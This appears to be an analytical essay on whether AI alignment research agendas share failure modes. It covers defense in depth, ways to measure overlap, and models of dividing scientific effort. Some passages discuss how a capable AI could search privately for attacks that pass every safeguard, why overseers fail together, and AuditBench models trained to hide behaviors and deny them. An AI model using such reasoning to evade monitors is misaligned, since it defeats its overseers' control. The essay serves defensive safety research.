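The clearest mismatch between Dung and Mai's text and their table concerns iterated amplification. They write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks both "no". Elsewhere they write that only debate and Scientist AI escape early deception, which suggests that at least the deception entry is wrong. Changing both entries to "yes" would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two and triple its overlap with RLAIF, from 0.14 to 0.43. It would also undercut the claim that iterated amplification is one of the two techniques with the fewest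 failure modes.

There are two smaller conflicts:

- The explanation for Scientist AI says that capability jumps are a failure mode, while the table has a question mark.
- The discussion of the middle group gives representation engineering a moderate cost and leaves out its problem with generalization. The table and the detailed explanation say that it is cheap and that bad generalization is a key failure mode.

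The overlap scores also depend on the three question marks. If all three became "yes", the overlap between debate and Scientist AI would rise from 0 to 0.50, while the overlap between debate and RLAIF would fall only from 0.83 to 0.71. The high scores within the cluster of four are more stable because they are based on many entries.

The scores also depend on which failure modes are on the list. Leaving out failure modes that affect only one technique makes techniques look more alike. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization score 1.00, but if the list also included two weaknesses unique to each, they would share six out of ten and score 0.60. Adding more failure modes that are general could raise or lower the scores.

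More important, the scores treat every failure mode as equally likely and equally harmful, so they can't be read as probabilities of joint failure. Suppose each failure mode has a 0.1 chance of occurring, independently of the others, and always defeats the techniques prone to it. RLHF and RLAIF would then both fail with probability 0.41, compared with 0.19 if each were just as likely to fail but their failures were independent. Debate and representation engineering would both fail with probability 0.13, compared with 0.08. The second pair's joint risk is much lower, but about three-quarters of it comes from the one failure mode they share.

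If the chance of bad generalization were 0.5 instead, debate and representation engineering would both fail with probability 0.52, but their overlap score would still be 0.17. A low score is reassuring only if the few shared failure modes are unlikely. For this pair, research on generalization could therefore be worth more than fixing several weaknesses that only one technique has.

Dung and Mai also limit their study to techniques meant to make a system safe through training and design. They leave out monitoring, evaluations and governance, but call these promising additional layers because they work so differently. Nuclear regulators would probably agree, since only the first of the five levels of defense that the NEA describes is about preventing faults. The others detect and control faults, keep accidents within limits, manage severe accidents, and protect people outside the plant if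 radioactive material escapes. Most of the seven alignment techniques belong at the first level, so high overlap among them is weak evidence that a full set of AI safeguards would fail together.

### When the threat looks for the holes

Safety experts often picture defense in depth as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, an image James Reason introduced. Each slice is a barrier, its holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in this model open and close at random, and that the model emphasizes chance rather than deliberate action.

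A capable AI system that wanted to escape control could look for a way through every layer of safeguards instead of waiting for them all to fail by chance. Safeguards that fail independently in accidents might therefore fail together under attack. Critics of layered AI safety argue that measuring correlations between failure modes misses the point, because an intelligent adversary can cause several unlikely failures at once.

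A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argued that once failures stop being random, the problem belongs to security rather than safety engineering. The commenter's example was data storage. Computers detect errors using checksums, short codes calculated from a file. A random error is very unlikely to leave the file and its checksum matching, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum.

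Wentworth's post compares using one AI system to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. People need the overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so they may not notice when it fails. Wentworth wrote in the comments that adding more AI overseers would not help much because their failures are "extremely highly correlated". Overseers could fail together even if no system was trying to deceive anyone. If a model's way of reasoning changed, every overseer trained on the old one might miss the change.

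The main reply is that an AI system would not know every defense it faced, and might be unable to discover the rest without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what the system can do, for example by restricting its memory or computing power, which makes it less able to attack the others.

Suppose ten independent safeguards each let through a tenth of all possible attacks. Only one attack in ten billion would get past all ten. A system that had to try attacks at random on the real safeguards would almost certainly be caught long before it found one that worked, but if it knew how the safeguards worked, it could search for such an attack in private and succeed on its first real attempt.

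Secrecy is therefore most useful for monitors and tripwires that developers can keep hidden and change often. It is less useful for the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare, since researchers have described all of them in public and future models may learn about them from their training data. Another commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* conceded that an AI system might avoid even hidden safeguards by working out which ones people were likely to invent, though developers could try to detect such strategic thinking.

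The objection is also weaker against training techniques than against monitors. If a training technique works, the resulting system will not try to defeat the other safeguards. A model can sabotage its own training only if it turns against its developers before training is over, which Dung and Mai call early deception. Monitors and restrictions matter most when training has failed, which is when the system is most likely to be an adversary. Tests against accidental errors will therefore make monitors look more independent than they are, so developers should also test them against a capable attacker who knows how they work.

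An extra layer can still be useful. The same commenter suggested allowing an AI overseer only to shut the other system down. If the overseer misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it. Wentworth replied that adding safeguards reduces risk only if they can't make failure more likely. The commenter acknowledged that an overseer sometimes can, since people might trust it too much and take bigger risks, and repeatedly retraining a system after the overseer caught it could teach it to avoid detection.

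If an overseer causes no such harm, its value depends on how often it stops attacks that have already got past the other layers. An overseer that misses one attack in ten would cut the remaining risk by 90% if its failures were independent of theirs. But if it missed nine in ten of the attacks that got past those layers, it would cut the risk by only 10%.

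## Ways to measure overlap between agendas

Dung and Mai used theoretical analysis to work out which techniques share failure modes, and researchers could check such judgments in several ways. The easiest measures use existing texts and author lists, but they are the least direct measures of the chance that agendas fail together, which is what a funder wants to know. More direct measures need expert judgment or experiments.

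### Similar texts and shared authors

One simple measure is the number of references two papers share. If each paper cites 40 works and 10 appear in both lists, they share a quarter of their references. Another measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from each abstract, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. An analyst can then calculate how far apart two agendas' papers are, or have an algorithm sort all the papers into clusters.

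The clusters a study finds depend heavily on which papers it includes and how it groups them. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) used embeddings of titles and abstracts and found five clusters, which followed authors and venues as well as topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms occur together in peer-reviewed papers and found four clusters quite different from those five, including one on controlling agents safely in uncertain environments.

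Many papers may fit no cluster. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) analyzed 1,891 machine learning papers, and one setting of the clustering algorithm produced 31 clusters and left 47.7% of the papers outside them. *Methodology* notes that the Arb reviewers' attempt at automatic clustering "wasn't very good".

Clusters of papers are more useful for finding research than for comparing its assumptions. The Map of Science, an online tool, groups papers by citation links and similar text. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, used it to locate work on robustness, interpretability and learning from rewards. But according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map, the connection between papers in a cluster may be unclear, and could be a shared subject or just a shared language.

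Abstracts often leave out even the aim of the research. Annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) labeled what each paper was trying to align AI with. They found no clear target in 69 papers, more than the 62 they labeled "safety". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends that researchers state what they are aligning and how they measure success, because "alignment" covers several distinct aims.

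Text similarity can therefore understate or overstate the overlap between agendas. It could miss the assumption about judging that RLHF and debate share, and it could group papers on AI control with papers on iterative alignment even though they make opposite assumptions about deception. Counting shared references has the same weakness, since critics cite the work they attack.

Measures based on people avoid some of these problems. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it shows active collaboration. They compared their network with chance in two ways, by shuffling the labels on authors and by rewiring the network at random while keeping each author's number of ties. The share of ties within one camp still depended on what they linked. It was 83.1% when they linked authors and 71.2% when they linked papers that had authors in common.

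Another possible measure is how many of a group's researchers came from each of the other groups, since people may bring their former group's assumptions with them. But they may also have left because they disagreed with those assumptions.

### Rao-Stirling diversity

Rao-Stirling diversity combines the size of agendas with the differences between them, which the Herfindahl index ignores. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, distinguishes three parts of diversity: how many types of thing there are, how evenly a system is spread over them, and how different they are. The formula is

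D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two agendas, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum counts each pair once.

Suppose three agendas have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every pair is 0.9 apart. Then D is 0.9 × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06), or 0.28. If the two largest agendas are only 0.1 apart, D falls to 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × (0.10 + 0.06), or 0.16. The Herfindahl index is 0.38 in both cases. Some analysts count each pair twice, which would double D to 0.56 and 0.32, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

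Rao-Stirling diversity is also harder to inflate by relabeling agendas. If a survey splits the largest agenda into two identical halves, the Herfindahl index falls from 0.38 to about 0.26, and the effective number of agendas rises from 2.6 to 3.9. D stays the same, because the distance between the halves is zero.

D then depends on the distances between agendas. Stirling treats these distances as judgments that vary with a person's perspective, and offers the formula as a way to explore them rather than as a definitive index. If the three agendas are RLHF, debate and representation engineering, text similarity might put each pair 0.9 apart, which gives a D of 0.28. If the distance is instead one minus the overlap in Dung and Mai's failure modes, D is 0.16.

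Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*, objects that the formula combines only two factors and distinguishes poorly between cities. In patent data for 20 cities, Boston and Rotterdam had the same score, and the scores correlated at about 0.9 with a measure based on shares alone. Such a high correlation is likely whenever most distances are similar, because they then act almost like a constant. The distances between abstracts that all discuss language models could easily be similar.

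D remains a better choice for this purpose than Leydesdorff's replacement, as long as analysts report D for several sets of distances. The replacement multiplies by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all shares are equal, so a perfectly even portfolio would have zero diversity. Two agendas could be far apart on nine assumptions and both fail because of the tenth, so D does not measure the probability that they fail together.

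### Coding assumptions

A more direct approach is to have several people read an agenda's main documents and record the assumptions it depends on. Krakovna's 2017 placement of research groups was an early version of this, done by one person. In a systematic version, raters would work independently, using the same list of assumptions and the same rules for what counts as evidence.

The rules should distinguish assumptions an agenda needs from those that only help it, since only the first kind sets an upper limit on a group's chance of success. Raters should also record assumptions that a document never states, along with the passage that led them to infer each one. Otherwise an agenda could look independent because its researchers wrote less about their assumptions.

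Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. Suppose two raters each mark an assumption as necessary for 90% of agendas. They would agree on about 82% of agendas even if they chose which ones to mark at random. If they actually agree on 86%, they exceed chance by only 4 percentage points out of a possible 18. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters would need to clarify the definition of "necessary" and rate the agendas again.

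*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a useful model, although it codes research practices rather than assumptions. Its registered plan calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas: RLHF, safety evaluations, interpretability and robustness. Two people would code each paper for five yes-or-no markers and report how often they agree. A pilot with one coder and 10 papers shows why the sample needs to be larger. Its upper limit on how common one practice might be was 27.8%, the figure the standard formula gives when none of 10 papers has it.

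Raters can agree closely and still get the coding wrong if they learned the subject from the same blog posts and all miss the same assumption, so the group should include critics of each agenda and people from outside the field. Each agenda's own researchers should then have a chance to object. If they say an assumption isn't necessary, they should explain how their work would succeed without it.

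### Asking experts what a failure would change

Coding each agenda's assumptions shows how agendas could fail together, but not how likely that is. Experts could estimate the likelihood by answering a question such as "If agenda A has failed, how likely is agenda B to work?"

Two of the agendas from the earlier example, A and B, share an assumption, and each has a 0.30 chance of working. If A fails, an expert should become less confident in the assumption, because A always fails if the assumption is false but only half the time if it is true. The assumption's chance of being true falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and B's chance of working falls from 0.30 to about 0.21. If the agendas were independent, B's chance would stay at 0.30.

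That drop is small enough to be lost in rounding. An expert who says 0.25 instead of 0.21 reduces the implied correlation from 0.29 to 0.17. The researchers should therefore also ask how likely B is to work if A has worked. Here the answer should rise from 0.30 to 0.50, because A's success would prove the assumption true. The researchers can also check the two answers against each other, since their average, weighted by the chances that A works and fails, has to equal B's overall chance of working.

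Experiments on how people judge such relationships give some reason to ask directly for a correlation instead. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods, which according to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) included asking for conditional probabilities. Asking for a correlation was the most accurate method, and it did not lead people to give mathematically inconsistent answers.

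Correlation is harder to interpret when each agenda either works or fails. If one agenda has a 0.30 chance of working and another has a 0.10 chance, their correlation can't be higher than about 0.51, which few people would guess. It makes sense to ask experts for both a correlation and the conditional probabilities, and to show them any conflict between their answers so that they can revise them.

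Questions about pairs of agendas also can't determine how likely all the agendas are to fail. Suppose there is a 0.11 probability that alignment is so easy that every agenda works, and that otherwise each works with probability 0.21, independently of the others. Every question about one or two agendas then has the same answer as in the shared-assumption example, but five agendas are much less likely to all fail.

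| | Shared assumption | Small chance that everything works |
|---|---|---|
| An agenda works | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An agenda works if one other has failed | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The fifth agenda works if the other four have failed | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| All five fail | 0.42 | 0.27 |

To estimate overlap, experts should consider what they would expect if several agendas had failed. Alternatively, they could estimate the chance that each coded assumption is true and each agenda's chance of success with and without it, and a computer could calculate the rest. Either way, the answers are opinions about events that may be years away, and experts can share mistaken assumptions just as agendas can. A study should publish the range of answers along with the average.

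### Testing techniques on the same models

The most direct evidence of overlap is a record of which techniques failed on the same test cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) designed *AuditBench* to compare tools for finding hidden behavior, but its tests could also provide such a record. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it.

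An AI investigator then questioned each model through chat, either alone or with one of 12 additional tools. It made 16 attempts per model in each setup. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses described the hidden behavior. The tools came from different lines of research. Some read or changed the model's internal activity, while others used only its outputs, for instance by making the model write the user's next message.

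To measure joint failure, an analyst would multiply two tools' failure rates on each model and average the products over all the models. If the average is higher than the product of the tools' overall failure rates, the tools tend to fail on the same models.

Two behaviors illustrate the calculation. On models that defer to users who are wrong, the investigator failed in 47 of 64 attempts with chat alone and in 23 of 64 with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it failed in 4 attempts with chat alone and 27 with Petri. If each behavior counts as one test case, the chance that both approaches fail is 0.145, slightly less than the 0.156 expected if their failures were unrelated. Petri succeeded less often than chat alone across the whole set of behaviors, but it would still be a useful second method.

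In the full results, tools sometimes failed on the same models, and sometimes one succeeded where others failed. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received training that explicitly penalized confessions. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. On models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a tool that generated many possible user messages found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that used the models' internals helped.

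Some of the shared failures may come from the investigator rather than the tools. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator a tool for completing raw text, but it did not use the tool in two-thirds of its attempts. A flaw in the test models could also look like a weakness that all the tools share. They found that about 11% of the examples in one kind of training had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

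A set of test models that mixes very easy and very hard ones will make almost any two tools look correlated, so analysts should also report results within each type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their implanted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and their main results come from a single base model. Tests on today's models also can't show what would happen with systems far more capable than people.

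Ordinary tests may reveal little about how monitors fail under deliberate attack. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) reports that two monitors' joint failures under attack were predicted much better by whether they relied on the same source of information than by their joint failures on ordinary items. Coding the assumptions behind each agenda may therefore reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

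### A study that combines the measures

A study of manageable size could compare 12 agendas, which form 66 pairs. Arb Research has published its lists of agendas and papers, along with its data and code, so the sample could include the six agendas with the most estimated staff and six drawn at random from the rest. The researchers would register their plan in advance and then:

1. Collect the fullest statement of each agenda and four of its papers, chosen at random. For each pair of agendas, calculate the similarity of texts, references and authors.
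2. Have three raters code each agenda against about 15 assumptions, marking each as necessary, helpful or not needed. At least one rater should be a critic of the agenda. Clarify or drop any assumption on which agreement beyond chance is below 0.6.
3. Ask 40 experts from companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities to estimate how likely each assumption is to be true. Each expert would also answer the conditional questions for five agendas, which gives about six answers per pair, and estimate the chance that all five fail.
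4. Test techniques from about six of the agendas on the same models, with and without an attacker who knows how the techniques work. Record whether each technique detects or removes the harmful behavior, and use several AI investigators so that one investigator's weaknesses do not look like shared failures.

The fourth step would test the other three. If coded assumptions and expert answers are good measures of overlap, they should be better than text similarity at predicting which techniques fail together. Six techniques form only 15 pairs, so the test could detect only a strong relationship. This step would have to leave out purely theoretical agendas, so estimates of their independence would still rest on judgment.

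The result would be evidence of a monoculture if the raters found that more than half of the agendas, together employing more than half of the staff, depended on the same assumption, and the median expert gave that assumption at least a one in five chance of being false. The test counts agendas as well as staff because iterative alignment is so large that it could account for most of the staff by itself.

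The result would count against a monoculture if it met two conditions. First, no assumption with more than a 5% chance of being false would be necessary for the work of a quarter or more of the agendas or staff. Second, the experts' estimate of the chance that every agenda fails would be close to what it would be if the agendas were independent. An intermediate result would suggest partial overlap. Because the cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers should fix them before they see the data.

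The effective number of independent bets would be a poor test by itself. Suppose all 12 agendas need the same assumption, which has a 0.6 chance of being true, and each has only a 0.10 chance of working if it is true. They would count as about nine independent bets because most would probably fail anyway, even though all 12 would fail if the assumption were false.

If techniques that raters coded as sharing a necessary assumption failed together no more often than the others, even under attack, researchers should not use the coding to declare a monoculture. They would first need to find out whether the raters had misjudged the assumption or whether it was simply true of the models tested. An assumption about superhuman systems could hold for every model available today, and researchers would then need to construct a test in which it fails to see how much depends on it.

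## Models of how a scientific community should divide its effort

Even if a field could measure exactly how much its agendas overlap, it would still have to decide how many researchers to put on each one. Philosophers of science have studied that decision for decades, first with algebra and later with computer simulations of scientists who choose between methods. The models leave out a great deal, and some of their best-known results depend on the simplifications, but they can still help identify which facts about a field make diversity worth its drawbacks.

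### When everyone picks the best method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist the better chance. The chemists are all rational, so they all choose it, which leaves nobody building models in case crystallography fails. They are "still working on the problem."

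In Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when n researchers use it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly the method responds to effort. Each additional researcher adds less to the chance of success than the one before. At k = 0.05, it takes 14 researchers to reach half of p. At k = 0.02 it takes 35, and at k = 0.01 it takes 69.

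Suppose a community of N researchers has two methods with the same k, and that p₁, the potential of the better method, is higher than p₂. The best split is the one where moving a researcher in either direction gains nothing, which happens when p₁e^(−kn) equals p₂e^(−k(N − n)). The number who should use the better method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

For a community of 100 researchers with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the best split depends on k. At k = 0.05, about 61 should use the better method and 39 the other, which gives a 0.74 chance of success, compared with 0.60 if everyone used the better method. The other method is only a third as promising, but it is worth pursuing because 61 researchers nearly exhaust what the better one can offer. At k = 0.02, about 77 should use the better method, and splitting raises the chance of success only from 0.52 to 0.55. At k = 0.01, the formula gives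 105, which is more than the whole community, so everyone should use the better method.

The formula amounts to dividing the community in half and then moving a fixed number of people, regardless of the community's size, to the better method. At k = 0.01 that number is 55, so a community of 100 should all use the better method, but a community of 1,000 should split 555 to 445. A growing field therefore has more and more reason to diversify, provided that newcomers to a popular method add less than the people already there.

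Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, so that progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. Suppose each method needs 60 researchers to reach its full potential. The best split of 100 researchers is then 56 to 44, which leaves both methods understaffed but gives a 0.76 chance of success, compared with 0.60 if everyone works on the better method. Understaffing is much less damaging here than in the earlier example, where an agenda with too few people achieved nothing, because a method with 44 of the 60 researchers it needs still achieves 82% of its potential. If each method needed 100 researchers or more, everyone should work on the better one.

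### What Kitcher assumes about correlation

Kitcher's calculation assumes that the two methods never both succeed. He made this assumption to simplify the algebra and said that similar conclusions follow without it. But it favors splitting effort, because the second method then succeeds only in cases where the first would have failed. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the correlation between the two methods' successes is −0.61, the lowest value possible for those probabilities.

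The effect of this assumption is easiest to see if each method has a chance p of being workable at all, and n researchers have a chance 1 − e^(−kn) of making a workable method succeed. The table shows how many of the 100 researchers should use the better method under three assumptions about correlation, with the community's chance of success in parentheses.

| k | The methods can never both work | Independent | The second can work only if the better one can |
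|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61 (0.74) | 68 (0.65) | 100 (0.60) |
| 0.02 | 77 (0.55) | 95 (0.52) | 100 (0.52) |
| 0.01 | 100 (0.38) | 100 (0.38) | 100 (0.38) |

If the methods are independent, splitting effort at k = 0.05 gains about a third as much as in Kitcher's version, and at k = 0.02 it gains almost nothing.

If a second method can work only when the better one can, and responds no faster to effort, splitting researchers between them never helps. A researcher would contribute equally to either method when both can work, but would achieve nothing on the second when only the better one can. A second method that responds faster to effort could be worth pursuing, even though it would add no protection against the better method's failure.

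Agendas fall between independence and this extreme when they share a necessary assumption but can also fail separately, as the five in the earlier worked example do. Kitcher's argument therefore gives much stronger support for staffing an agenda that does not depend on that assumption than for adding another that does.

### How rewards divide researchers

Kitcher contrasts the high-minded chemists with a community of "ruthless egoists" who want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more people join it. When methods respond very quickly to effort, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of the egoists settle on the better method, which is 75 in the running example. At k = 0.05 this approximation is rough, and the actual number is 85. The egoists then have a 0.70 chance of success, lower than the best possible 0.74 but well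 above the high-minded community's 0.60.

Self-interest does not always produce the best split. At k = 0.02, the best split would have 23 people on the worse method, but nobody has a selfish reason to leave the better one. When methods need a critical mass, a single person who switches to a method nobody else is using has almost no chance of the prize. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem by moving a whole team at once.

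The philosopher Michael Strevens made a related argument about the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to the first scientist to make it and little or nothing to those close behind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule as a way of dividing researchers among programs to benefit society as much as possible. The rule works especially well when later successes add little. It should also give researchers some reason to choose uncorrelated work, because someone who succeeds where everyone else fails has no rivals for the credit.

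In alignment, a second success can be very valuable, for example when a system needs more than one safeguard. The priority rule would under-reward the team that developed the second safeguard if people saw their work as another solution to a solved problem.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defense depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. A community that rewards only the first result gives others little reason to check whether it is right. Kitcher similarly assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. That may not hold in alignment research, since a deceptive model can pass safety tests. The field could reward a technique that does not work, and researchers might then stop looking for one that does.

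### When a community learns too fast

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is. Zollman (2007) studied a community that has to learn this from its own experiments. For example, doctors might choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, without knowing the new drug's success rate. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs.

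Doctors who prescribe the old drug learn nothing about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new drug, the mistake is permanent. This can easily happen, because in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients, the new drug works for fewer than half.

In a fully connected community, everyone sees a run of bad luck at the same time, and all may abandon the better drug. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbors, some never see the misleading results, so they keep testing it. Zollman found that communities with less communication reached the right answer more often but took longer.

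In a more general version of the model, from 2010, researchers could be uncertain about both options and could vary in how firmly they held their beliefs. When beliefs were easy to change, well-connected communities again settled on the worse option more often. When researchers began with very firm beliefs, the fully connected community did best, because nobody gave up an option too quickly and everyone saw all the evidence. Communities with firm beliefs and sparse communication did badly, since many still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

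Communities in these simulations benefit from transient diversity, a period in which they explore several options before settling on one. If the period is too short, the community may abandon the best option after a few bad results. If it is too long, people keep using worse options after the evidence is good enough to choose. The 2010 version includes a historical example, the long neglect of the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers.

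### Only for hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how much this result depends on the numbers in the model. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At 52.5%, only about 5% of batches of 1,000 trials would make the better option look worse than the old one, so a fully connected community is rarely misled.

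Larger communities also had less to gain from restricting communication. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1% success rate, the ring always reached the right answer, while the fully connected community did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected community.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each round produces little data. Even then, they prefer to let researchers see all the evidence and to prevent hasty decisions by having some of them keep testing the less popular option, or by having the community demand more data before it rejects an option.

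A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. A ring of eight did better than a fully connected group when researchers tried the worse-looking option 5% of the time, but did worse when they tried it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize.

Alignment research seems hard in the relevant sense, because few people test any one technique and today's experiments provide little evidence about systems far more capable than people. In the doctors' problem, choosing the wrong drug means one fewer success in every 1,000 patients, so a mistaken consensus is almost harmless. But two alignment techniques could look equally good in every test available now and differ enormously in how well they work later. A premature consensus would then do much more harm than in the model, and more of the same tests would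 not necessarily prevent it.

The models also usually assume that researchers judge results by the same standards. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) simulated researchers with different but equally legitimate standards. The simulated communities did best when members constantly shared every approach they had explored, including those they considered worthless, because an approach useless to one researcher could be valuable to another. Moderate differences in standards sometimes led to more satisfying results than complete agreement. Alignment researchers also have different aims, which gives them a reason to publish failed experiments as well as successful ones.

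### Do mavericks help?

Kitcher and Strevens explain how researchers who all reason the same way could still work on different things. In 2009, Weisberg and Muldoon considered whether researchers should also reason differently. Their model represents a research topic as a landscape in which each location is an approach and its height is the approach's significance. The landscape is flat except for two hills. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, "mavericks" avoid them, and "controls" ignore what others have done. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that adding a few mavericks to a community of followers greatly improved its performance.

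Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that much of this benefit came from programming errors. A follower was supposed to move toward a previously explored approach only if it was more significant than the current one, but the code also allowed a move if it was equally significant. An isolated follower on flat ground would therefore step back and forth forever. A similar error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

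The errors had large effects. In the original simulations, 200 followers found both peaks in 12% of runs, but with the corrected code they found both in every run. Ten of the original controls needed 6,075 rounds on average to find both peaks, while ten researchers who wandered at random until they reached a hill needed 249.

Weisberg and Muldoon argued that mavericks helped followers who were stuck. Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' code and recorded the two groups' discoveries separately. A community of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant approaches in 1,000 rounds. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers' share fell to 21%, while the mavericks explored 19%. The community improved because it had more researchers, and the mavericks did not make the followers more productive.

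Alexander and colleagues also modeled a community in which everyone followed the same rule: move away from colleagues who come too close, and occasionally have a flash of insight about the direction of a peak. With 100 researchers, half of these communities found both peaks within 37 rounds, compared with 54 rounds for communities of mavericks and 52 for communities of followers. With only ten researchers, they were slower than the maverick or follower communities that succeeded. Still, the model shows that a field can spread its researchers out without recruiting people who think differently.

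A funder of alignment research could therefore assign equally orthodox researchers to different agendas. However, someone has to think of those agendas first, and the simpler models usually start with a full list of options. People with unusual assumptions may be more valuable for proposing new agendas than for working on existing ones.

Whether researchers should copy one another also depends on the problem. Alexander and colleagues found that in more complicated landscapes, copying successful changes made no difference to the final result if similar approaches had unrelated values. If similar approaches tended to have similar values, copying sped up progress, in one case cutting the average time from 994 rounds to 508. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment research resembles. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extended Weisberg and Muldoon's approach and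 found that social learning and cognitive diversity helped only when problems were difficult enough.

Alexander and colleagues object that this model does not show the benefits of cognitive diversity, but they do not claim that such diversity is useless. The case for transient diversity is stronger because several different kinds of model support it.

### The price of staying diverse

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated factors help groups solve problems by keeping their approaches diverse for longer. Habit, errors in communication and sparse social networks can all widen a group's search or slow the spread of a solution. In simulations, mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between groups have had similar benefits. These findings don't make bias or distrust a good policy, because each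 has drawbacks that a better way of preserving diversity could avoid.

Exploration delays a community's adoption of the best available method, so some members use worse ones in the meantime. In medicine this can harm patients, and in alignment it could mean that developers go on using a weaker safeguard. If the options are easy to tell apart, the delay has no benefit, since the community would have found the right answer anyway.

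Another danger is that diversity stops being transient. Mild confirmation bias keeps some researchers working on a neglected option, but strong bias divides them into camps that accept only evidence that supports their view. Outsiders can also exploit a lack of consensus. The tobacco industry, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could similarly point to researchers who still doubted that it was necessary.

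Decision theory suggests a more efficient way to explore. Someone who repeatedly chooses between uncertain options can do well by usually picking the one that looks best and trying the others with a small probability, which can shrink as evidence accumulates. A community could do the same by keeping most people on the leading approaches and a few on the rest. Everyone could share their results, and nobody would have to be biased or uninformed. The few would face a greater risk of failure, so a funder may need to compensate them.

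This is harder to do in research than in a simulation. Researchers disagree about which options are promising, and they cannot change fields as easily as a simulated doctor changes drugs. Specialized equipment and years of training make it more practical to support a small group that stays with a neglected approach than to ask everyone to spend a little time on it.

Temporary isolation can also be useful if it has a definite end. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately, using different methods, before they compared results. The similarity of the images was good evidence that they were accurate, because the teams could not have copied one another's mistakes. Alignment researchers could do the same when they test whether a model is deceptive. This would help protect a single test against shared errors, and the researchers could still learn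 from each other afterward.

### Research with a deadline

In these models, diversity is worthwhile when the leading option could fail for reasons that do not affect the alternatives, and when the community still has time to use what it learns. A deadline mostly affects whether there is enough time.

A short deadline can make it better to concentrate researchers on one method. If k = 0.05 represents ten years of work in Kitcher's first example and effort accumulates steadily, two years of work corresponds to k = 0.01. The best split for 100 researchers then changes from 61 on the better method to all 100. This calculation goes beyond Kitcher's model, in which the methods' relative chances are the same over any period. A large workforce can offset a short deadline, since 1,000 researchers should still divide almost evenly at k = 0.01.

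Kitcher also has a model of choosing between two theories that includes the value of acting early. Exactly one theory is true, with probability q₁ for the likelier one and q₂ for the other. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community gives both theories enough researchers, it has a chance p of settling the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Otherwise it gains nothing. Dividing is better when

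pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

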